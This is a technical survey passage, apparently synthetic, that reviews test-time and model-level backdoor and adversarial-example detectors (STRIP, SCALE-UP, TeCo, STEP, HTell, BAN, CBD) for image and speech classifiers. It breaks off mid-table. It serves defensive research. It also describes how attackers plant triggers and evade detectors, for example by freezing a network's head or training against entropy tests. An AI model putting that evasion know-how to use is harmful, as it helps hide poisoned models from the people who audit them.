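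In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) applied six mild changes to CIFAR-10 images (noise, blur, rotation, brightness, contrast and JPEG compression). They scored each image by combining the share of changes that left its label the same with the change in the network's confidence. They report the AUROC, which is the chance that a random attacked image looks more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Against an ordinary attack, the AUROC was 0.83 at an attack strength of 2/255 and 0.73 at 8/255. Using the network's confidence alone gave 0.37 and 0.02, because the attack makes the network very confident in the wrong answer.

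Noise contributed little to detection. On its own it scored 0.58 at 2/255 and 0.06 at 8/255, so under the stronger attack the adversarial images looked far more stable than clean ones. This is probably because the noise was too weak. Its σ was 0.01, about a third of an 8/255 change, whereas the medical study mostly used noise several times larger than the attack. A tester who doesn't know the size of the attack therefore cannot be sure which noise level to use, or even whether unstable or stable outputs indicate an adversarial image.

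Kalita and Singh then gave the attacker a second aim, to keep the output stable under the six changes, and varied how much weight it carried:

| Attack size | Weight on stability | Attacks that succeed | Detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | none | 98% | 0.81 |
| 4/255 | moderate | 70% | 0.67 |
| 4/255 | heavy | 6% | 0.09 |
| 8/255 | none | 100% | 0.76 |
| 8/255 | moderate | 86% | 0.67 |
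| 8/255 | heavy | 9% | 0.05 |

The scores of 0.09 and 0.05 exaggerate the detector's weakness, since over 90% of those attacks failed to change the label. Kalita and Singh conclude that the attacker can fool the network or remain stable, but rarely both. The rows with moderate weight are less reassuring, because at 8/255 the attacker still succeeds 86% of the time against a detector that is not much better than guessing. Kalita and Singh tried only this form of adaptive attack and do not claim that the detector is robust.

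*Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in models that predict future video frames before choosing an action. Its detector measures how a model's noise-removing component responds at low noise levels. At a 5% false positive rate, it caught 62% of the weakest attacks and all of the stronger ones. An adaptive attacker pushed the detector's AUROC below 0.5 but, according to the paper, only by no longer corrupting the predicted frames. The paper concludes that the defence holds, but one type of adaptive attack is limited evidence for that conclusion.

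Detection rates are much lower in a study that counted only successful attacks. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses no noise and instead trains a second network to check the first one's answers, using attacks aimed at both. Against adaptive ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, the second network caught between 39% and 47% at a false positive rate of 5%, while the same kind of attack got past four older detectors 97% to 100% of the time. By Tramèr's calculation, the CIFAR-10 result amounts to handling about 30% of images robustly, which is believable because good classifiers do better than that at half the distance. The detection rate was below 3% against an ℓ2 attack on CIFAR-10, a type of attack the second network had not trained on.

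## Does perturbing an input reveal a backdoor trigger in it?

Perturbing an input often reveals a trigger if the trigger is a fixed pattern that survives the perturbation. The sign is an unusually stable label, whereas most adversarial examples have an unstable one, because an adversarial change fits a single image and noise tends to undo it. Someone who plants a backdoor usually wants one trigger to work on every image, and poisons the training data until the network returns the target class whatever else the picture shows. A clean image should therefore lose its label when a tester changes most of its content, but a triggered image may keep its label if the trigger survives. For example, Grosse and colleagues measured extra stability in triggered images under Gaussian noise.

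### Blending the input with other images

In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a detector that checks each input while the network is in use. Their main example is a network that classifies handwritten digits. They stamped a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of 600 training digits and relabelled them all "7". The trained network classified 98.86% of clean digits correctly and 99.86% of digits with the square as 7. They then blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn, and the network's prediction varied. When they stamped the square on the same 8 and repeated the blends, the prediction was 7 every time.

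For each incoming input, STRIP draws N random images from a small clean collection, usually 100, and blends each with a copy of the input. It runs the network on every blend, calculates the entropy of the class scores and takes the average:

H = (1/N) Σ H_n, where H_n = −Σ s_c log₂ s_c

Here s_c is the score of class c for blend n. STRIP flags the input if H is below a threshold.

H measures how widely the network spreads its probability across the classes for each blend. Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes, but that describes the entropy of the votes, which can differ from H. If the network labels four blends "5", "3", "0" and "7", each with nearly all its probability on one class, the votes have an entropy of 2 bits but H is close to zero. The test works because overlaying two photographs usually makes the network spread its probability over several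 classes. Overlaying digits has much less of this effect. Clean digits had an average H of about 0.2 bits, compared with about 1 bit for clean CIFAR-10 photographs. The maximum for ten classes is 3.3 bits.

The tester sets the threshold from clean inputs alone. Gao and colleagues fit a normal distribution to the clean values of H and choose the threshold so that the fraction of the distribution below it equals the chosen false positive rate. For one CIFAR-10 network, the mean was 0.97 bits and the standard deviation 0.30, so a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold near 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 = 0.27 bits. The normal distribution fits poorly at very low rates. For the digit network, it places about 0.4% of clean inputs below zero, although entropy cannot be negative. The tester can avoid this problem by ranking the clean values and counting up from the lowest until reaching the chosen fraction.

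The table shows the share of triggered images that STRIP missed. Each row comes from 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images.

| Images | Trigger | Missed at 2% false positives | Missed at 1% | Missed at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Small square | 1.1% | 1.85% | – |
| Handwritten digits | Heart as large as the image | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
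| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | Small pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues report an overall miss rate of 0.46% at a false positive rate of 1%. All the misses came from the small square trigger on digits. Zero misses in 2,000 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.15%, but clean and triggered images were far apart for the small CIFAR-10 pattern. The lowest H for a clean image was 0.029 bits, and the highest for a triggered image was less than 10⁻⁸ bits.

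STRIP also detected faint triggers. With a CIFAR-10 trigger at 90% transparency, it missed 0.1% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It narrowly separated clean images from images with a Hello Kitty pattern covering the whole picture. The lowest entropy for a clean image was 0.0035 bits, and the highest for a triggered image was 0.0024 bits.

The test is fairly fast. Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and they added 6.1 milliseconds to a classification that took 4.6. To choose N without any triggered inputs, Gao and colleagues suggest raising it until the standard deviation of the clean values stops changing much.

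STRIP blends the input with other images instead of adding Gaussian noise, so the certificate from randomised smoothing doesn't apply to it. That certificate relies on the overlap between the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby images. STRIP produces a finite set of blends, one for each image in the tester's collection. Changing the input slightly changes every blend, and the old and new sets will normally have none in common. A network could answer differently on the two sets, so the result for one input doesn't guarantee the same result for nearby inputs. The other tests described below also lack this guarantee.

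### Text and sound

*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) replaces words in text inputs, because blending does not work for words. The detector replaces a random 70% of a passage's words with the most distinctive words of another passage. One network classified 100-word film reviews as positive or negative, and its trigger was seven particular words at fixed positions. On average, only about two of the seven remain after the replacement, so the test depends on the network responding to part of the trigger.

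At a false positive rate of 3%, the detector missed 10.3% of triggered reviews. With only two classes, about half of the replacement text comes from reviews that share the input's label, and this text is unlikely to change how a clean review is classified. Drawing the replacement words only from the opposite class reduced the misses to 2.05%. Even with this change, the detector missed 7.1% of triggered reviews at a false positive rate of 1%. On a set of consumer complaints, it missed 19.6% with one type of network and 6.1% with another.

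In tests on spoken digits, where the trigger was a burst of noise, the detector mixed each recording with other recordings. It missed just over 5% of triggered recordings for each of two networks at a false positive rate of 3%. Excluding the missed recordings that had failed to activate the backdoor lowered the miss rate for one network from 5.3% to 3.55%. Gao and colleagues conclude that, in general, a stronger attack is easier to detect. They also tested the detector on an image network that another group had backdoored and published. Its trigger worked 97.4% of the time, less often than in their own image networks, and the detector missed 7.3% of triggered images at the same false positive rate.

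### Multiplying the pixel values

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) also tests for excessive stability, but with a different perturbation. It multiplies every pixel value by, for example, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, and caps the results at 1. A dark value of 0.1 becomes 0.3 in the first copy and 1 in the last, while any value above a third reaches full brightness in the first, so most of the photograph soon bleaches out. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label, and a high score is suspicious. The tester needs only the predicted labels, whereas STRIP also needs the class scores.

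The assumption is that the network has overfitted to the trigger, so that a brightened trigger still works. Guo and colleagues support it with a theorem about a simplified kernel model, which predicts using a weighted average over similar training examples. The theorem holds in the limit where half of the training images are poisoned, but their own attacks poisoned 5% to 10%. Their experiments are better evidence. Even when they lowered this to 0.4%, and the trigger worked less than 70% of the time, the test had an AUROC above 0.95 for the triggered images that were classified as the target class.

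They compared several detectors on CIFAR-10 and also tried a version of their own test that adds increasingly strong random noise instead of multiplying. That version is the closest of these tests to randomised smoothing. The table gives the AUROC.

| Trigger | STRIP | Random noise | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.989 | 0.939 | 0.971 |
| Patch added only to images of the target class | 0.941 | 0.816 | 0.947 |
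| Patch whose position and appearance vary | 0.971 | 0.976 | 0.969 |
| Faint fixed pattern over the whole image | 0.671 | 0.698 | 0.816 |
| Slight warp (WaNet) | 0.475 | 0.497 | 0.918 |
| Hidden pattern specific to each image | 0.498 | 0.421 | 0.945 |

Both STRIP and random noise detect patches well but do no better than guessing on the last two triggers. Guo and colleagues suspect that invisible triggers spread over the whole image are less robust to noise. Blending probably fails on the warp for a similar reason, since the second image adds edges that aren't warped. So each test detects triggers that survive its perturbation, and a trigger can survive one kind of perturbation but not another.

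### Uneven stability

*Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a test, TeCo, that applies 15 common image corruptions to the input, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, TeCo records the lowest level at which the label changes, or 6 if it never does. The score is the standard deviation of these 15 numbers. A clean image's label tends to change at similar levels across corruptions, while a triggered image's label withstands some corruptions and changes at low severity under others.

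With four corruptions, a clean image might score 2, 3, 2 and 3, which has a standard deviation of 0.5. A triggered image might score 6, 6, 1 and 1, with a standard deviation of 2.5. An image that kept its label under every corruption would score 6 each time, with a standard deviation of zero, so TeCo would treat it as clean. TeCo therefore avoids the false alarms that very stable clean images cause in STRIP, but it misses a trigger that survives every corruption.

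Liu and colleagues tested seven kinds of trigger on five datasets, with two networks for each. TeCo's AUROC averaged 0.94 and STRIP's about 0.69. Against the input-aware attack, which gives each image its own trigger, TeCo scored 0.905 on one CIFAR-10 network and STRIP scored 0.283. STRIP's low score means that triggered images usually had higher entropy than clean ones. A tester could do better by flagging high-entropy images instead, but would have to know which kind of trigger to expect. TeCo's weakest result was 0.682, for a simple patch on a different CIFAR-10 network, where STRIP scored 0.736.

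Detection also depends heavily on the network. On a large transformer trained on ImageNet photographs, STRIP scored 0.944 against the same input-aware attack. Even for fixed patches on CIFAR-10, STRIP scored 0.989 in Guo and colleagues' experiments but 0.790 on Liu and colleagues' first network. The patch worked only 95% of the time on that network, which could explain only a small part of the gap.

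### Combining both signs in audio

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *STEP*, built a detector for speech systems that looks for triggered inputs whose labels are either too stable or too fragile. Its first branch mixes the recording with random speech, using five draws at each of three mixing ratios, and records how often the label changes at each ratio. A clean recording should lose its label. The second branch applies 11 mild distortions, such as background noise, room echo, a small change of speed or a filter that removes high frequencies. A clean recording should keep its label, but a trigger that depends on a precise acoustic shape may stop working, and the label then changes back.

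Each branch has its own anomaly detector, trained only on clean recordings. STEP combines the two detectors' scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less among clean recordings. To check a recording, STEP uses 26 perturbed copies and only the model's predicted labels.

On a network that identifies 251 speakers, STEP had an average AUROC of 0.979 across seven types of trigger, compared with 0.904 for STRIP. The equal error rate was 4.5% for STEP and 13.5% for STRIP. This is the error rate at the threshold where a detector misses triggered recordings as often as it flags clean ones. The next table gives the AUROC for three triggers and shows what each branch contributes.

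| Trigger | STRIP | Mixing only | Mild distortions only | STEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tone | 0.9997 | 0.998 | 0.895 | 0.9997 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.766 | 0.566 | 0.944 | 0.977 |
| Echo of a particular room | 0.762 | 0.581 | 0.940 | 0.957 |

A fixed tone survives mixing, as a patch does. The other two triggers alter the whole recording and are mostly detectable by their fragility. STRIP does better on them than STEP's mixing branch, perhaps because STRIP uses the class scores as well as the labels.

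SCALE-UP's AUROC was 0.50. Many speech systems adjust each recording to a standard loudness before classifying it, which cancels any multiplication. On a system without this step, SCALE-UP scored above 0.98. TeCo averaged 0.23 and fell to 0.05 for the room echo. Reversing the room echo score would give 0.95, so TeCo's measurements did separate the recordings, but in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues attribute this to corruptions that disrupt clean speech more than they disrupt the triggers. They also describe TeCo as flagging unusually consistent predictions, while Liu and colleagues flag inconsistent ones. If Wang and colleagues scored TeCo as they describe it, the scoring explains part of its failure.

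STEP also worked on other systems, though less well when both the network and the task changed. Its equal error rates were 10.6% and 11.7% for two networks that recognise spoken commands. Wang and colleagues also played triggered recordings through a loudspeaker and recorded them on three phones, 180 times in all. STEP detected every recording that still activated the backdoor.

Other recent detectors use a different perturbation or none. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) measures how much the detections of a network that locates objects in a scene vary when the background changes and when the objects in focus change. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, try to remove the trigger instead of everything around it. Their method divides the image into regions, fills in one region at a time with plausible content and flags any region whose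 removal changes the label. Removing the main object would change a clean image's label too, so the method skips large regions. *DetectViT* (2026) compares the attention heads inside a vision transformer, the components that process the image in parallel. It was faster than every detector it was compared with, most of which have to run the network on many altered copies of the image, but it needs access to the network's internals.

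### Attackers who know the test

An attacker who controls training can teach the network to behave normally under a known perturbation. Gao and colleagues tried this against STRIP by blending triggered images with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training data. The trigger still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of clean and triggered images became similar. However, the attack also raised the entropy of clean inputs above 3 bits, close to the maximum. A tester could recognise this as abnormal only by knowing what entropies other networks produce. Gao and colleagues did not test an attack that aimed for an ordinary level of entropy.

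To evade SCALE-UP, Guo and colleagues trained a network to classify triggered images correctly once their pixel values were multiplied. This lowered SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, but it also made the trigger fragile. Fairly weak Gaussian noise stopped the trigger working in many images, but hardly affected an ordinary trigger. They suggest noise as a simple defence against this attack. An attacker could presumably train the trigger to survive noise as well, but they did not test this.

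Evading TeCo weakens some attacks more than others. Liu and colleagues added a training penalty that made the model respond to corruption in the same way for triggered and clean images. For a fixed patch on CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC fell from 0.91 to between 0.58 and 0.67, but the trigger then worked only 30% to 74% of the time, compared with 95% before. For an invisible image-specific trigger, the AUROC fell to 0.59, while the trigger still worked 92% of the time and clean accuracy fell by three points. Liu and colleagues stress that evasion reduces the attack's performance, but many attackers would accept that loss. The same attack was much less effective on two other datasets, where TeCo's AUROC was still about 0.91.

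Wang and colleagues argue that evading both of STEP's branches is hard because a trigger that survives distortion will also tend to dominate a mixture, but they leave testing this to future work.

### False alarms and the strength of the perturbation

Some clean inputs are as stable as triggered ones. Guo and colleagues found that clean images of certain classes kept their labels much more often than those of other classes when their pixel values were multiplied, so they were more likely to raise false alarms. They corrected for this by comparing each score with those of 100 clean images from the same class. This raised the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 0.928 to 0.933.

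They also report that SCALE-UP can fail on handwritten digits and traffic signs, and suggest that networks overfit to clean images in such simple datasets. Another reason for the failure on digits is that multiplying the pixel values hardly changes the picture, because black pixels stay at 0 and white ones are already at the maximum of 1. Traffic signs can be difficult for STRIP too. It made no errors on them in Gao and colleagues' own test, but in Liu and colleagues' comparison its average AUROC was only 0.69 on one traffic-sign network and 0.67 on another.

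A perturbation can reveal a trigger only at strengths where clean and triggered inputs respond differently. If it is too weak, both keep their labels, and if it is too strong, the trigger stops working and both labels change. A tester can use clean inputs to find how strong the perturbation must be to change ordinary labels, but cannot check whether the trigger would still work at that strength without a triggered input. Using several strengths, as STEP does with its mixing ratios, makes it more likely that one of them falls in the useful range.

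It is hard to set a threshold without clean data. When Liu and colleagues used a fixed threshold of 1 for every dataset and network, TeCo classified about 79% of inputs correctly in tests where roughly half the inputs carried triggers. In practice, triggers would be much rarer, so most alarms would be false. This would be true even at STEP's equal error rate of 4.5%.

A flagged input is also weak evidence that the network has a backdoor, though Gao and colleagues treat it as a sign that this is very likely. A threshold set for a false positive rate of 1% will flag about 1% of clean inputs even in a network with no backdoor. A single input with entropy a million times lower than any clean input's would be much stronger evidence, as would a run of flagged inputs that all receive the same label and share a visible feature.

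## Does noise reveal a backdoored model when the trigger is unknown?

Noise can reveal many backdoored models if the tester adds it inside the network and the attacker did not prepare for the test. The evidence on noise added to the input is contradictory.

Without a triggered input to perturb, the tester has to look for a bias in the network itself. A backdoor that overrides everything else in a picture may make the network so prone to predicting the target class that it assigns even pure noise to that class.

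### Noise-response curves

Erichson, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Noise-response Analysis for Rapid Detection of Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, built a test on this idea. They add Gaussian noise to a set of images, run the network on them and count how often its highest class score is above a threshold γ. The result at noise level σ is

T(σ) = (noisy images with a top score above γ) / (all noisy images)

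Repeating this at increasing σ gives a curve. The tester can also feed in pure noise without the images, so that the test needs no data. If T is high and most of the confident answers are the same class, that class is the suspected target.

Erichson and colleagues found that adding noise to the input makes backdoored models predict the target class. The test is fast because it runs the network forwards and doesn't search for a trigger.

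A high T is evidence of a backdoor only if clean models of the same kind have a low T, and testing a single clean model can't establish that. If one clean network in five had a T above 50%, a comparison with a single clean model would miss this four times out of five. Someone inspecting an unknown model also has to fix σ in advance, and the best σ for one architecture may work poorly for another.

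### Clean networks can be confident about noise too

There is a mathematical reason to expect clean models to vary. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input.

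If a noise image is multiplied by a larger and larger number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, each class score changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the rates differ between classes. The gap between the leading class's score and the others therefore grows without limit, and the leading class's probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues proved this for almost every starting image, under the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same rates in every direction.

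Pure noise at level σ is a fixed random pattern multiplied by σ, so the theorem applies to the noise-response test. If nothing limits the pixel values, T(σ) must approach 100% as σ grows, even for a clean ReLU network. Clean and backdoored networks can therefore differ only in how soon T(σ) rises, and a tester needs many clean models to know what is normal.

In Hein and colleagues' experiments, clean curves would have risen early. They multiplied uniformly random images by a factor α and looked for the smallest α at which a clean network was 99.9% confident. The median was 1.5 for handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers. At α = 8.1, the root-mean-square pixel value is 4.7, so a clean CIFAR-10 network can give near-certain predictions on noise with a σ of about 5 if the pixel values aren't clipped. The comparison is inexact because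 uniformly random images, unlike Gaussian noise, have a positive average, but the result makes relying on a single clean baseline look very unsafe.

Training can also remove the signal. Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training data of a clean CIFAR-10 network and trained it to assign all classes equal probability on those images. Its average highest class probability on new noise images of the same kind fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the minimum for ten classes, while its error on real photographs stayed at 8.87%. An attacker could presumably do the same when planting a backdoor, flattening the noise-response curve at least for the kinds of noise used in training.

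### Noise inside the network

In *APEX*, Ren and colleagues add the noise to the network's hidden activations after every ReLU layer, just as they do when measuring escape noise. They prove why the answer stops depending on the input if the noise is strong enough.

Suppose that a ReLU unit receives σa + d, where σa comes from the noise and d from the input. Its output differs from σ × ReLU(a) by at most the size of d. With a = 2 and d = 5, the output is 7 at σ = 1 and 205 at σ = 100. The input contributes 5 in both cases, while the noise contributes 2 in one and 200 in the other. The same holds from layer to layer, so the activations at layer ℓ are

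σv_ℓ + r_ℓ, where v_1 = ξ_1 and v_ℓ = ReLU(W_ℓ v_(ℓ−1)) + ξ_ℓ

Here W_ℓ is the layer's table of weights and ξ_ℓ is its random noise before scaling by σ. The term v_ℓ depends only on the noise and the weights. The input affects only r_ℓ, which stays below a fixed limit however large σ becomes.

The final class scores therefore consist of σ times a noise term, plus a remainder of size at most C. If the leading class in the noise term is ahead by δ, the input can't change the answer once σ is above 2C/δ. With C = 10 and δ = 0.5, the threshold is σ = 40. New noise can put a different class in the lead, so the answers still vary from run to run, but as σ grows their distribution approaches one that depends only on the model. The network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds to its sums, also lose their influence because they are part of the remainder.

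The theorem applies to both clean and backdoored networks and doesn't determine which class will be the most frequent output, so that had to be found by experiment. Ren and colleagues tested five attacks, including an ordinary patch, a blended pattern and the input-aware attack, on three combinations of architecture and dataset. Under strong noise, the predictions of clean models stayed spread over many classes, while backdoored models predicted the target class in the vast majority of runs. The entropy of the backdoored models' predictions was close to zero on average.

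This collapse onto the target class did not depend much on the details of the test. Gaussian, uniform and Laplace noise produced nearly the same distribution of answers. Networks with two other activation functions in place of ReLU collapsed in the same way. In backdoored CIFAR-100 networks, adding noise to any single ReLU layer was enough to concentrate the answers on the target class.

The type of network mattered more. The collapse was weaker in shallow networks than in deep ones. Ren and colleagues expected this because they think a small network has less spare capacity to devote to the target class. The answers of backdoored vision transformers shifted towards the target class as the noise grew, but partly spread out again under stronger noise. A tester who used only one very high noise level could therefore miss the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover transformers, which rescale their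 activations at every layer and so stop the noise from growing freely.

*APEX* presents the collapse as a way of studying networks and gives no detection rates. The average entropies for clean and backdoored models are far apart, but a tester would also need to know how many clean models have an entropy near zero.

### The conflict over input noise

Erichson and colleagues' finding conflicts with a result in *APEX*, where Ren and colleagues also added noise to the inputs of ten backdoored CIFAR-100 networks. Strong noise tended to push a network's answers towards one dominant class, but that class was not the attacker's target. Ren and colleagues don't discuss the earlier finding.

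Clipping is one possible explanation. Ren and colleagues clip the noisy pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. At σ = 3, clipping sends about 87% of the noisy copies of a mid-grey pixel value (0.5) to exactly 0 or 1, and at σ = 100 it sends 99.6%. The picture becomes a random pattern of fully dark and fully bright values, and raising σ further hardly changes it. Without clipping, a typical value at σ = 100 is 100 times the full range from dark to bright. At that distance the theorem by Hein and colleagues applies, and the large values greatly amplify any bias in the weights towards one class.

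Results from adding noise to a single hidden layer support the same conclusion. Noise added after the first ReLU layer enters the network almost as early as input noise but is not clipped, and it still moved the backdoored networks' predictions to the target class. This evidence is only suggestive, because noise in a hidden layer can create combinations of activations that no image would produce.

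The explanation works only if the noise-response test does not clip pixel values and uses noise much larger than their range from dark to bright. Otherwise, the choice of models or the measure is the more likely cause.

The noise-response test computes T, the percentage of answers with a top score above γ, while Ren and colleagues average the probability of the target class. These measures could disagree on the same network. If a network labels every noise image "ship" with a score of 0.6, all its answers are the same class, but T is zero at γ = 0.99. If another network is 99.9% confident every time but divides its answers evenly among ten classes, T is 100% even though the answers don't favour any class.

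A large experiment supports the doubts about input noise. In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2019) trained between 1,000 and 2,000 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, about half of them with patch backdoors. As a baseline for their own method, they fed the networks random images with pixel values in the normal range of 0 to 255. They trained a simple classifier to tell clean networks from backdoored ones by their class scores on these images, and tested it on networks with triggers it had not seen. The table gives the AUROC for VGG and ResNet, two common image network designs.

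| Networks trained on | 1 noise image | 5 noise images | 10 noise images | Best with optimised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Traffic signs (VGG) | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Traffic signs (ResNet) | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.94 |

Random images within the normal range distinguished backdoored networks from clean ones for digits, but were little better than guessing for colour photographs. The last column shows that clean and backdoored colour networks did differ detectably when Kolouri and colleagues used up to ten test images, which they had optimised on hundreds of networks known to be clean or backdoored.

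The experiment differs somewhat from the noise-response test. The triggers worked on images from only one class, so training put less pressure on the network to let the trigger override everything else. The classifier also used the raw class scores instead of counting confident answers. But the experiment included hundreds of clean networks for comparison, so its results reflect how much clean networks vary.

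Researchers could settle the conflict fairly easily. They could train, say, 100 clean and 100 backdoored networks for each of several architectures, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and run every network on the same noise with and without clipping. They would record the confident share and the winning class at every σ, choose σ and γ using half of the networks, and report error rates on the other half. If clipping explains the conflict, backdoored networks will collapse onto the target class only without clipping. If they don't collapse in either case, the 2020 result probably depended on the particular models. If clean networks become just as confident as backdoored ones, the confident share is useless by itself, and a tester would have to look at which class wins. Training the networks would take almost all of the time, since the tests are quick.

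### Searching for the worst change to the neurons

A tester can also perturb the network's weights. According to Ren and colleagues, simple random noise on the weights typically doesn't drive a backdoored model to its target class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, instead search for a harmful perturbation. They multiply each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, and adjust these numbers to maximise the network's error on a few clean images.

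In a clean network, the resulting mistakes are spread over many classes. A backdoored network contains a shortcut to the target class, and the search tends to find it because it is an efficient way to cause errors. The mistakes then concentrate in the target class.

The search starts from a random point, and its results varied too much between attempts, so Xu and colleagues added a second step. They find a set of features just before the last layer that is enough to classify the clean images correctly, and switch those features off. In a backdoored network, the remaining features include those the trigger uses. The test runs clean images through the perturbed network with only the remaining features, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one class.

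BAN correctly classified 350 of 360 CIFAR-10 networks (97.2%) in a test covering three architectures and five attacks. It detected 290 of the 300 backdoored networks and flagged none of the 60 clean ones, which is compatible with an actual false positive rate of up to about 5%. The ten it missed included five of the 60 networks with blended patterns, one of the 60 with a patch and one of the 60 with a warp.

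BAN took 56 seconds for a CIFAR-10 ResNet and 19 minutes for one trained on 200 ImageNet classes. The tester needs full access to the weights, as well as a set of clean images, here 1% the size of the training set. BAN is a noise test only in a loose sense, because it searches for its perturbation instead of drawing it at random. Results about random noise, such as the theorem behind the certified radius, therefore do not apply to it.

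### Random inputs to the last layer

Random noise works much better when the tester bypasses most of the network. An image classifier has a large first part that turns a picture into a list of features, often 512 numbers, and a small final part, the head, that turns those features into class scores. *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector, HTell, that feeds random feature lists straight into the head. For most architectures, HTell averages each class's probability over all the random lists. If the highest average is above a threshold, it flags the model and reports that class as the backdoor's target.

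When the head is a single layer, random probing is very sensitive to small weight changes that favour one class across many features. The score of class i is w_i·h + b_i, where h is the list of features, w_i the weights for that class and b_i its bias. If every feature is uniformly random between 0 and 1, the average score is half the sum of the weights, plus the bias. Raising each of 512 weights by only 0.01 would raise the average score by 2.56, which multiplies the odds of that class by about 13.

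Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, point out that each triggered training image pushes the target class's weights towards that image's features, until the network predicts the target class with high confidence. Depending on the attack and the architecture, most of the target class's weights may rise, only a few may change, or the bias may rise instead.

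HTell's main test covered 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, with several architectures and four datasets. HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged nine clean ones (2.11%), taking an average of 13 milliseconds per network. On a subset of these networks, Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector that searches for a small trigger for every class, found only 47% of the backdoored ones and took over six minutes for each CIFAR-10 network.

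Where backdoors are rare, most of the models HTell flags would still be clean. But HTell is fast enough to screen a whole model-sharing site, and a slower test such as BAN could then check the flagged models.

Yu and colleagues call the method data-free because it needs no images, but they needed 85 clean and 485 backdoored networks to choose the type of noise, the measure and the threshold for each architecture. For EfficientNet, the true positive rate was 96.8% with Gaussian noise and 62.5% with uniform noise, while for VGG16 uniform noise was better by 24 points. A tester with a new architecture would have to train a new set of networks first. When Yu and colleagues ranked models by their scores without a threshold, backdoored ones were still near the top, so a tester could at least use HTell to decide which models to examine first.

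Poisoned training data might also affect the head by making the target class larger, though this can't be the whole explanation. Relabelling 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images raises the target class's share of the data from 10% to about 19%, and a clean network trained on equally uneven data might look suspicious too. But HTell still found 43 of 48 backdoored ResNets when only 1% of the images were poisoned, and it flagged only three of 175 clean traffic-sign networks, whose training classes are naturally very uneven in size. It would be worth checking whether class size affects the noise-response test and *APEX* too.

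Some backdoors shift each class to its neighbour, so they have no single target class. To detect these, Yu and colleagues compare the responses of all the classes with the average for known clean networks. This version found 693 of 700 such backdoors and wrongly flagged eight of 210 clean networks.

Noise may not be necessary. DFBScanner, a detector by Yu, Fang and colleagues, reads the last layer's weights and biases directly and looks for a class with unusual values. It had a true positive rate of 97.17% and a false positive rate of 0.95% on a similar collection of networks, and took about a millisecond per network. An older detector that checks only for the class with the highest average weight did much worse in the HTell comparison, finding 58% of backdoored networks with a false positive rate of 16%. Success apparently depends on the test responding to several kinds of unusual weights,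 and random probing is one convenient way to achieve that.

An attacker can evade HTell by planting the backdoor without changing the network's head. Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its head and retrained the rest to plant the backdoor. HTell's true positive rate fell to 10.7% on CIFAR-10 and 5.0% on traffic signs. The attack lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, and the triggers worked slightly more often than before. Adding the noise one stage earlier raised the detection rate back to about 90%, but an attacker who expected this could presumably freeze that stage too. Yu and colleagues did not test how many stages an attacker could freeze before the backdoor stopped working.

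## What can smoothing prove about backdoors?

Smoothing can prove that a detector will catch every backdoor whose trigger is small and survives noise. If the noise is added to the training data instead, smoothing can prove that a limited amount of poisoning will not change a prediction. Many ordinary backdoors fall outside both proofs, including one that is triggered by a bold sticker and planted by poisoning 5% of the training images.

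### Local dominant probability

The first proof is for CBD, a detector by Xiang and colleagues that inspects a trained network before deployment. The tester has a small set of clean images, but no triggered images and no training data. The attacker may have controlled all of the training. The method assumes that the backdoor has one trigger and one target class.

CBD measures a network's **local dominant probability**, s. The tester takes one clean image from each of the K classes, runs the network on 1,024 noisy copies of each, and averages the K noisy output distributions. The largest entry in the average is s:

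s = the largest value, over all classes c, of (1/K) Σ_k p_c(x_k)

Suppose that a network recognises four traffic signs and has a backdoor with the target class "yield". The votes on noisy copies of four clean images, in per cent, might be:

| | Stop | Speed limit | Warning | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 35 | 5 | 5 | 55 |
| Speed-limit sign | 5 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| Warning sign | 5 | 5 | 30 | 60 |
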